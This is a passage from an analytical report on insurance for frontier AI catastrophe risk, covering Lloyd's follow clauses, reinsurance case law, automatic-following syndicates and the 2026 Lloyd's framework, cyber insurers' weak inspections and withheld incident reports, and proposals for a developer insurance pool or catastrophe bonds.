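A's own share probably protects the followers better than the threat of arbitration does. A would lose £25m on the invalid £100m claim, five times the most it could owe its followers. Colin Biggers & Paisley add that a lead has a reputation to protect, because insurers can decline to follow it next time. Reputation works well as a check for ship repairs and software errors, where another claim may come within a month. It would work less well for a risk that produces one enormous claim in a generation, since the followers might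 have no smaller claims by which to judge the lead.

### Where reinsurers have more room to object

Reinsurers often sign follow clauses too. In English law, a reinsurer can raise an objection that the follower in Roar Marine could not, though lawyers sometimes treat reinsurers' follow clauses as interchangeable with those between co-insurers.

The leading case is Insurance Company of Africa v Scor (1985). As Colin Biggers & Paisley summarise it, a reinsurer must follow an insurer's settlement if the insurer acted honestly and took all proper and businesslike steps in reaching it, and if the claim, as the insurer recognised it, falls within the risks that the reinsurance covers as a matter of law.

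Suppose an insurer settles a claim for £100m and its reinsurer has agreed to bear £60m. The reinsurer can't refuse to pay just because its expert thinks the accident happened differently. It can refuse if it proves that the insurer ignored an obvious exclusion, because the insurer must settle claims in a businesslike way. This is hard to prove, since a later court treated failing that test as equivalent to professional negligence. The reinsurer can also refuse to pay for damage outside the dates of its own contract, even if a foreign court has ordered the insurer to pay for it.

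Colin Biggers & Paisley also apply both conditions to follow clauses between co-insurers. That is hard to reconcile with Roar Marine, which concerned co-insurance and rejected the businesslike condition. The better view seems to be that this condition applies only to reinsurance, unless co-insurers write it into their own clause. A reinsurer can fairly question how well the claim was investigated because its dispute is with the insurer that investigated it, whereas a follower's dispute is with a customer who had no part in the investigation.

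It is less clear whether the second condition carries over. Aigaion had to follow the syndicates even though its terms differed from theirs. A follower whose own policy plainly excluded the loss would have a stronger argument, particularly if its clause promised only to follow settlements of claims under that policy. A court would be very unlikely to make a follower honour a settlement that the customer obtained by deceiving the lead.

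American courts generally ask whether the insurer settled in good faith. Details vary between states, but a reinsurer that has promised to follow the insurer's settlements usually has to pay if the settlement was at least arguably within the insurer's policy. Ordinary carelessness by the insurer rarely releases the reinsurer, which normally has to show something worse, such as recklessness or collusion with the customer. An American reinsurer may therefore have to pay for a careless settlement that an English one could reject.

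Reinsurers that want more control can ask for it in the contract. In Scor, the reinsurance also had a claims co-operation clause, which required the reinsurers' approval for any settlement. The court held that this clause greatly weakened the promise to follow. An insurer that settled without approval couldn't rely on the settlement and had to prove that it owed its customer the money. Colin Biggers & Paisley think it unclear whether such clauses generally give reinsurers a defence beyond the two Scor conditions. A claims control clause goes further and lets the reinsurers run the negotiations.

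An AI pool could use either direct insurance or reinsurance. Under English law, reinsurance would protect members somewhat better against careless settlements, unless the contract provided otherwise. A developer with a claim would probably prefer direct co-insurance with a strict follow clause, because the other insurers couldn't refuse to pay over the lead's mistakes.

### What a claims decision leaves open

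Aigaion had to follow the settlement although no court had decided whether the syndicates owed anything. The syndicates had disputed the claim before paying a compromise of $779,500, and Teare had no evidence of why they chose that figure. They may have thought the claim was valid, or that it was invalid but expensive to fight. Aigaion was bound either way because it had promised to follow settlements whether or not they were correct.

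If 15 followers each pay their share of a settlement, their payments are no evidence that the lead was right, because none of them had to investigate the claim. A regulator or court trying to learn whether an AI system caused an accident shouldn't count those payments as 15 more opinions.

At Lloyd's, a claims clause lets the lead accept or refuse a claim, agree the amount, and resolve any remaining dispute, but it doesn't let the lead decide how the customer runs its business. Insurer A can refuse the software company's claim if the company broke a testing condition in the policy, but it can't use its power over claims to add such a condition.

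Some follow clauses cover more than claims. The one in Roar Marine also covered surveys and changes to the policy, and the one in Roadworks let the lead agree new terms for all the insurers. With a clause like that, A could negotiate a testing requirement with the software company and bind the other insurers to it. The company would still have to agree, and the other insurers would be relying on A's opinion that the tests were good enough.

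## Following a lead insurer's price without assessing the risk

A follower at Lloyd's usually can't contest a claim that the lead has approved, but its underwriter did read the terms, consider the price and decide to take a share. Some investors now give up that decision too, and take the same small share of hundreds of contracts at whatever price the lead on each contract has set.

Followers accept the lead's price without assessing the risk partly because assessment costs money. If a follower takes 3% of a $2m premium, it collects $60,000, and a $20,000 assessment would use a third of that before it paid any claims. A lead with a 25% share collects $500,000 and can easily afford the same assessment. Skipping assessments also lets a follower take small shares of 400 contracts instead of large shares of 20, which limits its loss from any one contract. And the broker can place the contract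 faster because it knows in advance that the follower will take its 3%.

This convenience may harm the rest of the market. A lead that charges too little normally struggles to find followers and has to raise its price, but followers that accept every price remove some of that pressure. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, warned in 2025 that more delegation could bring in too much capital and push prices down. Later that year, Lloyd's said it would not let these arrangements perform worse than the rest of the market, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA CEO Report Q3 2025* (2025).

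### Consortia and facilities

In a Lloyd's consortium, several managing agents authorise another one, the consortium manager, to accept risks for them. When the manager accepts a risk, every follower automatically takes its agreed share, according to Lloyd's guidance page *Consortia*. If follower B has 30% of a consortium and follower C has 20%, and the manager insures a solar farm for £40m, B covers £12m and C covers £8m without either seeing the file. Aviva and Axis have set up a consortium like this for British renewable energy projects, with £200m of capacity. The consortium will also share findings from risk engineers, according to Insurance Age's *Aviva and Axis partner on renewable energy Lloyd's consortium*.

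The followers can limit the manager's authority before it accepts any risks. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Guidance Notes Applying to Lloyd's Model Consortium Agreement LMA3145* describe an agreement that sets out who may accept risks, which types they may accept, the largest policy they may write and the most premium they may take in a year. The agreement normally lasts no more than 12 months. The manager can't pass its authority to anyone else without the followers' consent, and the followers can ask to see certain risks before the manager accepts them. Lloyd's also requires the manager to disclose its fees and any better terms it gets for itself.

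"Facility" is a looser term that usually means capital a broker has arranged in advance to take a fixed share of every contract that meets certain criteria. A consortium member chooses one underwriter and can review that underwriter's record every year, but the investors behind a facility may follow dozens of lead insurers and usually depend on the broker to tell them what they have bought.

A specialist AI underwriter from outside Lloyd's could manage an arrangement similar to a consortium, but Lloyd's wouldn't recognise it as one. The agreement would also have to name a syndicate as lead for the Lloyd's members.

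### Cortina syndicate 1956

The clearest recent example of automatic following is Cortina, a reinsurance syndicate that the broker Aon and the investment company Blackstone announced on 6 November 2026. Cortina will take shares of treaties, which are reinsurance contracts that each cover a group of an insurer's policies. Aon (2026) says that, for clients that join, Cortina will take 3% of each eligible treaty that covers property catastrophe losses above a set amount, and 5% of every other eligible treaty that Aon arranges.

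Suppose an insurer in Florida wants reinsurance for up to $100m of hurricane losses. The lead reinsurer sets the premium at $10m and takes 25% of the risk. Cortina accepts the lead's terms and takes 3%, so it receives $300,000 before costs and could owe up to $3m. If a hurricane causes a $60m loss and the lead agrees to pay, Cortina follows that decision. The lead then owes $15m and Cortina owes $1.8m.

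Four parties therefore divide the work that a traditional reinsurer would do by itself:

| Party | What it does for Cortina |
|---|---|
| Aon | Brings the contracts |
| Lead reinsurers | Set the price and terms of each contract and decide claims |
| Funds managed by Blackstone | Supply capital |
| QBE, an insurer | Runs the syndicate as managing agent and is responsible for its underwriting |

Blackstone will invest through London Bridge 2, a company that turns insurance risk into securities for investors. Legal 500's *Connecting Capital And Insurance Risk* (2026) reports that investors had put $2.9bn into Lloyd's through London Bridge by the end of 2025. Aon's clients will receive a dividend based on Cortina's share of their reinsurance, which gives them a reason to join.

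Cortina had not insured anything when Aon announced it. Lloyd's governing council had approved it in principle on 16 October, but Cortina still had to complete set-up tasks and get final permission before its planned start on 1 January 2027. Cortina therefore provides no evidence yet that this kind of following makes money.

### How a fair price can still lose money

An automatic follower can lose money even if the lead's prices are right on average. In a hypothetical set of 100 contracts, each with a premium of $1m, half are better than they look and will cost 85% of their premium in claims and expenses, while the other half will cost 105%. Only the lead can tell the two groups apart.

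| What the follower takes | Premium | Claims and expenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all 100 contracts | $5m | $4.75m | $250,000 profit |
| 10% of the worse 50 contracts | $5m | $5.25m | $250,000 loss |

In the second case the lead has kept the better half of the contracts for itself. That choice hurts the follower, which can't see it, even though nobody has lied about any contract and the average price across all 100 hasn't changed.

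The lead can do this damage without keeping every good contract. The follower breaks even when 75% of its contracts come from the worse half, and loses money above that. If the lead only modestly favored itself when allocating good contracts, the follower would still make a profit, but a smaller one, and might blame bad luck for years.

Reinsurance buyers and brokers can also select against the follower. An insurer may send its worst treaties to the newcomer and save the best for reinsurers it has known for years. A broker earns commission when it places a contract, so it may be tempted to use automatic capital for contracts that others have refused.

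### The October 2026 framework

Lloyd's published rules for these structures on 16 October 2026 in a bulletin called "Framework for broker-originated reinsurance structures within Lloyd's". They apply from 1 January 2027. The law firm Proskauer summarises them in *Lloyd's Sets The Guardrails For Broker-Originated Reinsurance Structures* (2026).

**Lead reinsurers must provide at least 25% of the capacity.** Without this rule, a lead with a 2% share could set a careless price and leave almost all the loss to others. The managing agent must also agree which reinsurers are on the panel. On the Florida treaty, the lead would lose more than eight times as much as Cortina if the price were too low. However, Proskauer says the 25% comes from "lead reinsurers", which could mean several firms combined. If three split it equally, each would have only about 8%. A large share also doesn't prevent a lead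 from making an honest mistake about the price.

**An insurer must offer all of its eligible treaties with the broker, or none.** This rule most directly addresses the example of the better and worse halves. An insurer with ten eligible treaties can't give Cortina a share of only the worst two. Because Cortina's percentages are fixed, nobody can give it 10% of the bad treaties and 1% of the good ones either. Some selection could still occur, because an insurer might place its best treaties through a different broker, and insurers whose whole portfolios are poor may be the most eager to join.

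**The managing agent's side must supply at least 19.99% of the syndicate's capital.** A managing agent that only collected fees would gain from growth even if the contracts were bad. With this stake, its side would bear about $20m of a $100m loss, so it has a reason to question the broker's figures and the lead's price. Aon's announcement doesn't give the size of QBE's stake. Brokers can't own these structures or put capital into them, because a broker that did could profit by steering clients' contracts into its own fund. Lloyd's has allowed closer ties elsewhere. Amwins (2025), an insurance distributor, announced a new syndicate backed by its own money and money from AIG and Blackstone's funds.

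**At most 10% of a broker's treaty portfolio, measured by premium, can go into these structures.** Proskauer describes the cap as a precaution while the market gains experience, and expects Lloyd's to revisit it. The cap probably also helps preserve price discipline, since leads must still persuade ordinary reinsurers to take most of each broker's business.

**The managing agent must be able to check the prices.** The broker usually knows the portfolio better than the managing agent or the investors do, so it must be able to send the managing agent data at least monthly, including details of individual contracts. The managing agent needs strong pricing skills of its own and enough data to challenge the broker's assumptions. In Proskauer's account, the 19.99% stake encourages independent assessment of the leads' prices, and there is no separate duty to reprice every contract. Such a duty would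 bring back much of the cost that automatic following is meant to save.

Lloyd's also wants the structures to make an underwriting profit across good and bad years, with claims and expenses at 95% of premiums. It also tests "indexation", which seems to mean the share of eligible business that a structure actually follows. If this hasn't reached 70% by the third year, Lloyd's and the managing agent must agree what to do, and they may close the structure. Proskauer notes that the framework doesn't define how to measure the 70%. The aim still makes sense, because a fund that follows only a small part of the business can't count on getting average contracts.

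### Five developers are not a portfolio

Automatic following works best when the leads' mistakes cancel out. Suppose a lead typically misjudges the right price for a contract by 50%, and each mistake is independent of the others. The typical error in the average price is then 50% divided by the square root of the number of contracts:

- with 400 property contracts, 50% ÷ √400 = 2.5%
- with five AI developers, 50% ÷ √5 ≈ 22%

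A follower that expects a 5% profit can usually absorb a 2.5% pricing error. A 22% error could leave it with far too little premium, even if the lead was careful and had no conflict of interest.

Mistakes shared across contracts are worse, because following more contracts doesn't reduce them. If every property lead relies on the same hurricane model and it makes all their prices 10% too low, following 400 contracts instead of five doesn't protect the follower. Property investors can reduce this risk by following leads that use different models, or by covering fires and earthquakes as well. In a frontier AI pool, one lead would probably use a single method to price cover for all five developers. If that method overlooked a way AI models can fail, all five prices would be wrong in the same direction.

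The managing agent's checks would also find much less in an AI pool. A property facility produces claims every year, so a lead whose contracts keep losing money will eventually stand out. An AI pool could go years without a catastrophe even if its lead had badly underestimated the risk, so monthly reports would do little to show that the price was too low.

Some of the safeguards would still be useful. An all-or-nothing rule could stop a developer from insuring its riskiest model in the pool and its other models elsewhere. It could also require every follower to insure the same percentage of each of the five developers' risk, so that the lead couldn't keep the safest for itself. Requiring the lead to keep a minimum share of the risk would discourage carelessness, but the right size for that share depends on what the lead can gain by getting the price wrong.

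Lloyd's 10% cap would be harder to copy, since there is no large, ordinary frontier AI portfolio of which the pool could be a tenth. Each follower could instead limit its share of each policy. One lead with 25% and 25 followers with 3% each would fill a $2bn policy. After a total loss, the lead would owe $500m and each follower $60m, which a large investor could survive. Investors might reasonably accept this without trusting the lead much, as members of the nuclear pool accept small shares of large policies. But only the lead would have examined the developer, and dividing the policy into small shares would not make its price more accurate.

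A consortium would suit frontier AI better than a facility. The followers could choose one underwriter for its technical knowledge and set strict limits on what it accepts. They could also require it to show them each policy before signing, which would be slow for 400 contracts but practical for five. Each follower could then read the lead's reasoning and refuse a share, even if none of them could test the model.

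Lloyd's framework already bars automatic following structures from taking on contracts with a type of cyber war clause that leaves some state-backed attacks covered when they spread beyond the countries at war. Such attacks could hit many companies at once. Lloyd's must also be consulted before these structures involve captives, which could affect a developer that wanted to insure itself through one. The framework doesn't appear to mention frontier AI, but a widely used model could also cause losses at many companies at once, which would give Lloyd's similar reasons to be cautious.

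## Cyber insurance: limited inspection and withheld incident reports

A follower insurer can read the lead insurer's reasoning only if the lead has examined the customer and recorded its findings. Cyber insurers, which cover companies against hacking and data theft, have often done neither. Their record is the main evidence against expecting insurance to make AI safer.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. Some researchers expected this too, and the slides for *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) quote an earlier prediction that insurers would mine their data to suggest best practice. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz, who studies insurance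 law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that cyber insurers instead paid for breaches and did little to prevent them. They expect the same of AI insurers.

### Questionnaires and cheap policies

Cyber insurers mostly assess a customer by sending it a long questionnaire. Suppose one question asks whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The company says yes, but it has forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts, and a hacker gets in through one of them. The insurer couldn't have spotted the gap from the answer. Because insurers find security hard to assess, most set premiums by revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. A company that spends more on security therefore pays about the same premium as before.

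Competition makes this worse. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that brokers and customers press for light assessments, and that many insurers stick to questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers. The cost of inspection probably discourages it too. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $5m policy costs between $2,500 and $25,000. A $20,000 technical inspection would use up most of even the highest premium.

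Frontier AI insurance wouldn't have this cost problem. In the earlier example of five developers, the premium is $60m for $2bn of cover, so a $2m inspection would take about 3% of the premium. Competition could still weaken the inspection if developers could choose between several insurers, but a single pool would face less of that pressure.

Many insurers require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, but Schwarcz and Wolff say they often lack good evidence about which of these work best. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Insurers failed to foresee the 2019 and 2020 surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

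Schwarcz and Wolff support these claims mainly with the history of the market. They don't report in either article how many insurers relied on questionnaires alone, or measure how many breaches better inspections would have prevented. They have stronger evidence that lawyers stop investigators from writing down what went wrong.

### How incident reports go missing

After a breach, a company's insurer often sends it to a law firm, which then hires investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Companies do it in this order because legal privilege lets them withhold certain documents from people who sue them. In American law, privilege can cover what investigators tell a lawyer to help the lawyer give legal advice. A related rule covers documents that a company produces because it expects a lawsuit. But a report that the company would have needed anyway to repair its systems may get no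 protection.

In 2019, thieves stole data on 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. A federal court ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the customers suing it, and lawyers responded by limiting written reports even more, GCN (2022) reported. *Privilege Under Fire*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that an unprotected report can serve as "a roadmap for plaintiffs". It also discusses a similar dispute over a 2022 breach at the Australian health insurer Medibank.

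*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, conducted between 2020 and 2022. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half usually told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose reports, so insurers were sending customers to lawyers who kept information from them.

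Insurers almost never received anything in writing from the investigators. Instead, the lawyer usually answered factual questions by phone. One interviewee described lawyers who presented slides to insurers but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs.

Lawyers' main reason for withholding incident reports from insurers was that a company can lose privilege by showing a document to an outsider. Several thought that an insurer probably wouldn't count as an outsider, since it shares the customer's interest in defeating a lawsuit. But no court had settled the question, and they didn't want to test it on a client. Some also feared that the insurer would use the report to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

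These interviews are good evidence of how and why incident reports are withheld, but the researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. Lawyers' habits may also have changed since 2022. Still, the researchers reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms with ties to more than two major cyber insurers, so the practices are unlikely to be rare.

### Why insurers accept this

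A cyber insurer usually pays for the lawsuits that follow a breach as well as the clean-up, so a frank report on the breach can cost it money. Suppose a company ignored a known weakness for a year, and the victims sue for $10m. They have a 20% chance of winning without a written report and a 50% chance with one. The report raises the expected payout from $2m to $5m, and the insurer bears the difference. The insurer is unlikely to learn enough from one report to justify that extra $3m. Insurers in the study gave this reason, and some interviewees added that insurers that demanded reports could lose customers.

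Inspecting a customer before any breach can create the same problem. If the insurer's engineer recommends nine repairs and the customer makes three, a victim can use the list to show that the customer knew about the other six. One lawyer in the study gave nearly the same example about investigators' recommendations. The insurer would have to pay a claim supported by evidence from its own inspection.

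Some lawyers tone down security assessments for this reason. One told a security firm to leave a damning assessment as a draft. But most interviewees doubted that such fears stop many companies from checking their security, because preventing a breach matters far more than avoiding an awkward document.

Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers are too cautious, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. But a frontier AI catastrophe would almost certainly lead to lawsuits, which could run to billions of dollars, so a developer's lawyers would have better reasons to avoid putting findings in writing. The pool's manager might well agree with them, because the pool would pay the claims.

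### Signs of improvement

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through partnerships with cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* goes further and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

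Neither article gives figures, and companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication. Scanning is a real improvement on an annual questionnaire. A scan from outside can find a server that lacks a security update, but it would reveal little about how carefully a frontier developer tests a model, or what the model can do inside the company before release.

Some insurers have also started to demand reports. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and of another that had drafted a policy term requiring customers to hand over every report. A third insurer tried talking to customers after paying their claims, when they no longer risked losing the payment, but the customers and their lawyers often still revealed little.

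Insurers can also learn by pooling data. Cyber insurers do this through an organisation called CyberAcuView, and Trout and colleagues want a similar database for AI incidents. They also suggest that insurers require a structured investigation report before settling major claims. Pooling helps when each insurer sees too few incidents to find a pattern, but it can't recover findings that nobody wrote down. With only five developers, entries would also be hard to keep anonymous, because the other developers could probably guess whose incident it was.

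### Profitable insurers and safer customers

Schwarcz and colleagues describe the evidence that insurers improve cybersecurity as "quite limited". Trout's figures in the insurers' favour are loss ratios (claims paid divided by premiums earned), which measure whether insurers charged enough. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, the industry's loss ratio was 32.4%, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. Only about 5% of the insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

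A low loss ratio doesn't show that customers became safer. If an insurer collects $100m in premiums and pays $60m in claims, its loss ratio is 60%. If it doubles its prices and its customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 30%. Insurers can also lower the ratio by excluding the worst attacks, and Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contributed to their profits. None of these figures measures whether insured companies have fewer breaches than similar uninsured ones.

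Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved staff onto poorly protected home systems, and notes that the ratios later fell. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, so the pandemic was probably only part of the cause. Insurers had not anticipated the danger, and one underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that the firm then rebuilt its ransomware model "from my understanding and not from real data".

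### What an insurer can do without an exact price

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk, but argues that they can still reduce harm. Even a crude premium can affect what economists call a company's activity level, which is how much it does rather than how carefully it does it. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that doesn't take a particular precaution.

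Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2bn loss, and the risk grows in proportion to the use of its models. The insurer can't tell how careful the developer is, so it charges a premium of $60m a year, which also grows in proportion to use.

| What the developer does | Expected yearly loss | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the use of its models | Rises by $20m | Rises by $60m |
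| Spends $5m a year on tests that halve the risk | Falls by $10m | Stays the same |

The premium makes growth more expensive, but it gives the developer no reason to run the tests. They cost $5m and prevent $10m of expected losses, but the insurer gets the saving. The insurer can solve this by making the tests a condition of cover. It needs to know that the tests are worth their cost and that the developer has run them, but it doesn't need to know the developer's exact risk.

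This is a good answer to the claim that insurers can't make anyone safer without pricing each company's risk accurately. It works best for precautions that are clearly useful and easy to check. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. They use it to show how hard AI is to secure, but it also suggests access controls as an obvious requirement for insurers to impose. The 97% figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of unbreached companies that also lacked controls.

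Frontier developers probably already have basic access controls, but the precautions that would prevent a catastrophe are much less obvious. Trout gives the example of a defence against hidden instructions that hijack an AI system. An insurer could check that a developer had installed one, but new attacks might soon defeat it, so the insurer would have to keep updating the requirement.

The argument about activity is weaker for frontier developers. Paying an extra $60m or losing a $50m policy would hardly matter to a company with Anthropic's cash. How much a model is used is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, since thieves could steal a dangerous model before it had any paying customers.

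Trout also concedes that insurers lose a key tool when their premiums ignore precautions, and that their lawyers sometimes prevent companies from learning from incidents. Trout wants clearer liability rules and wants governments to require more transparency. This is fairly close to what Schwarcz and Wolff propose, which is that the law should make companies report AI incidents and require tests and audits before anything goes wrong. They disagree mainly about how much insurance would add, and Trout would also require developers to buy it.

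To get franker reports, Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' work after a breach confidential even when no lawyer is involved, but requiring the company to publish a standard set of facts about the attack. Investigators could then criticise the company in writing, and victims and insurers would still learn what happened.

### What reaches the followers

Without a rule like this, followers would know even less about an incident than the lead does. Suppose a developer in a pool has a serious incident, and its lawyers tell the investigators to report only by phone. The lawyers then brief the lead, which writes a summary for 25 followers. The investigators' findings would reach the followers only after both the lawyers and the lead had retold them. One insurer in the interviews said even its own briefings were often too confused to answer simple questions. At Lloyd's, the lead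 on a complex claim must make the experts' reports available to followers, but that doesn't help if the experts wrote no reports.

A lead insurer that obtains a written report may be unable to share it with the followers. Lawyers who hesitate to show a document to one insurer will hesitate even more to show it to 26, and the developer may agree to provide it only if the lead promises to keep it confidential. The lead might then be unable to tell the followers why it trusts the developer.

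The reports that do circulate could also mislead the followers. Some lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when the company had good security and the attackers got in anyway. Followers who judged a developer by its written reports would see the incidents it handled well and miss the worst ones. A pool could reduce this bias by requiring the same short list of facts after every incident, such as which safeguards were running and how long the problem went unnoticed. Developers might accept this, because lawyers in the study objected less to facts than to opinions and recommendations. The pool could charge more to any developer that refused.

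## Proposals for a frontier AI pool

A pool can charge a developer more for withholding information only if the developer has to stay insured. Otherwise the developer can refuse to answer the pool's questions and go without cover, which it hardly needs, instead of paying the higher premium. Several proposals for a frontier AI pool therefore start with a law that requires developers to buy insurance or pay for one another's catastrophes.

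### Trout's insurance mandate

In the 2025 article, Trout proposes requiring insurance only from the few developers at the very frontier, and only for catastrophes that the law names. Each policy would have a limit of about $2bn or more. It could not exclude causes that insurers usually exclude, such as critical infrastructure failure or the use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could not satisfy the law with a pure captive, and its insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best.

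For comparison, Trout describes a weaker mandate that would make many AI companies buy about $100m of cover for all sorts of harm. Several insurers would probably compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and wait for claims to show whether their prices were right. Google and Microsoft would use their own captive insurers. Trout expects a captive to do little to restrain its parent, because it shares the parent's optimism and wish to beat competitors.

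Trout works for AIUC, the startup that sells insurance for AI agents, and AIUC could benefit from a law requiring AI companies to buy insurance. Trout says that the research was complete before the job at AIUC began and that AIUC did not fund it.

Trout estimates that a few specialist insurers might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300m policy would then cost $18m to $30m a year. Technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the limit for errors-and-omissions cover. Trout expects insurers to offer no cover much beyond $500m. These estimates come from conversations with insurers, not from policies sold, and insurers may well quote high prices when talking informally about a new risk that frightens them.

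The 6% to 10% range is a poor guide to the price of a $2bn policy, which is four times the size at which Trout expects supply to run out. Even at 10%, the policy would cost $200m a year, or about 0.15% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. Trout is probably right that the leading developers could afford it, but a 20% discount for good safety practices would save a developer only $40m a year.

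The power to refuse cover would matter much more. If the law requires insurance and only one insurer sells it, that insurer could stop a developer from operating legally by refusing cover. This would be close to the nuclear regulator's power over a licence, but the insurer would not be a public authority.

Trout doesn't want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development, so the proposal includes two ways to guarantee a supply. Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers, like the reactor operators' NEIL. It would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers. If the developers failed to form one, the government would make insurers offer the cover through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects the association to charge more and spend less on preventing accidents, so that threat should push developers towards the mutual. Trout compares this step to the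 creation of American Nuclear Insurers, but compelling insurers would go further because that pool is voluntary.

The mutual would also have to raise the money that insurers won't provide. In the earlier example of five developers, each developer's equal share of the pool's capital would be $400m if their losses were independent and $2bn if they shared a flaw. Collecting this money in advance would be much safer than billing developers after a catastrophe, when investors might be abandoning every AI company at once.

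Either body would probably be the only insurer of these risks. Trout sees this as an advantage, because competing insurers can copy one another's safety research and so have less reason to pay for it. But Trout also warns that a single insurer might save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. When victims have to prove negligence, courts tend to compare the defendant with the rest of its industry. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the other four start to look negligent, and the same insurer covers them too.

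Strict liability would remove this incentive, since the insurer would pay whether or not the developer had met the industry's standards. In the 2024 paper, Trout proposed making only the developer strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap. He mentions $200bn as a level above which raising the cap would probably not make anyone more careful.

### Other ways to divide the loss

Four other proposals rely less on a single large insurance policy. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests that private insurance pay first, then an industry pool, then federal reinsurance. Trout and colleagues sketch layered catastrophe cover in which the government pays losses that exceed the private layers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make developers pay the damages that a bankrupt competitor can't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes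 selling the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What it covers | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | A few frontier developers, by law | Catastrophes named in the law | A mutual or a joint underwriting association | The staff of that body |
| Stetler | Frontier developers, by law | Ordinary losses and catastrophes | Private insurers and the pool, with federal reinsurance for catastrophes | The industry runs the pool |
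| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers, through a mutual | Catastrophes | Some mix of the mutual, bond investors and other developers, then the government | The mutual oversees its members; the government's role is open |
| Friedman | All frontier developers, by law | Damages that the responsible developer can't pay | The responsible developer, then the others | Courts decide liability; a formula sets the shares |
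| AI Frontiers | Developers that issue bonds, perhaps by law | Disasters that meet the bond's definition | Investors, up to the amount they put in | Safety assessors influence the price; the definition settles payment |

Of the pools in the first two rows, Trout's would cover only catastrophes, while Stetler's would cover frequent, smaller losses and leave catastrophes to the federal government. Members of Stetler's pool could learn from regular claims whether its managers were competent, but that record would be less useful in a catastrophe. The government would also bear most of the risk that makes frontier AI different from other software.

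Friedman's proposal resembles the nuclear operators' retrospective premium, but each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Suppose one of five developers causes $60bn of damage and can pay only $20bn. The other four owe the remaining $40bn. If their risk scores are in the ratio 4:3:2:1, they pay $16bn, $12bn, $8bn and $4bn. Friedman suggests basing the scores on the computing power a developer uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but as with a premium based on use, a developer would not pay less for running more safety tests.

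Friedman hopes that developers with so much at stake will monitor one another. They would certainly want to, but a developer is unlikely to let competitors inspect its unreleased models. Friedman also suggests that developers could form mutuals to insure against these bills. A mutual's staff could do the inspections that competitors couldn't.

Claims settlement would be harder to arrange. Once the responsible developer has lost its $20bn, it has no financial reason to argue about the next $40bn. The other four would want to control the defence, or at least approve any settlement, and Friedman's article leaves open whether they could. Following insurers at Lloyd's accept the lead insurer's settlement partly because the lead pays a share of every extra pound, whereas the developer being sued would pay none of that $40bn.

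Friedman normally wants the developer at fault to run out of money before the pool's other members pay, because this preserves its reason to be careful. But bankruptcy might scatter the developer's safety researchers or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. Friedman therefore considers letting an official trigger the payments earlier, perhaps as loans that the developer must repay. The official would have to decide that a company that had just caused a catastrophe was useful enough to save from bankruptcy.

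Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside both the AI and insurance industries. Suppose investors put $400m into a company created for the bond, which keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, the money goes towards the damage. If none does before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

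AI Frontiers calculates the coupon from a guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. For novel risks, it assumes that they would want another four to six times this expected loss as compensation:

- lower coupon = 2% + 4 × 2% = 10%
- higher coupon = 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

If five developers each paid $10m a year, their $50m would support about $350m to $500m of bonds. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years. The 2% is not based on any record of AI catastrophes, so neither estimate would be more reliable if these coupons matched Trout's premiums.

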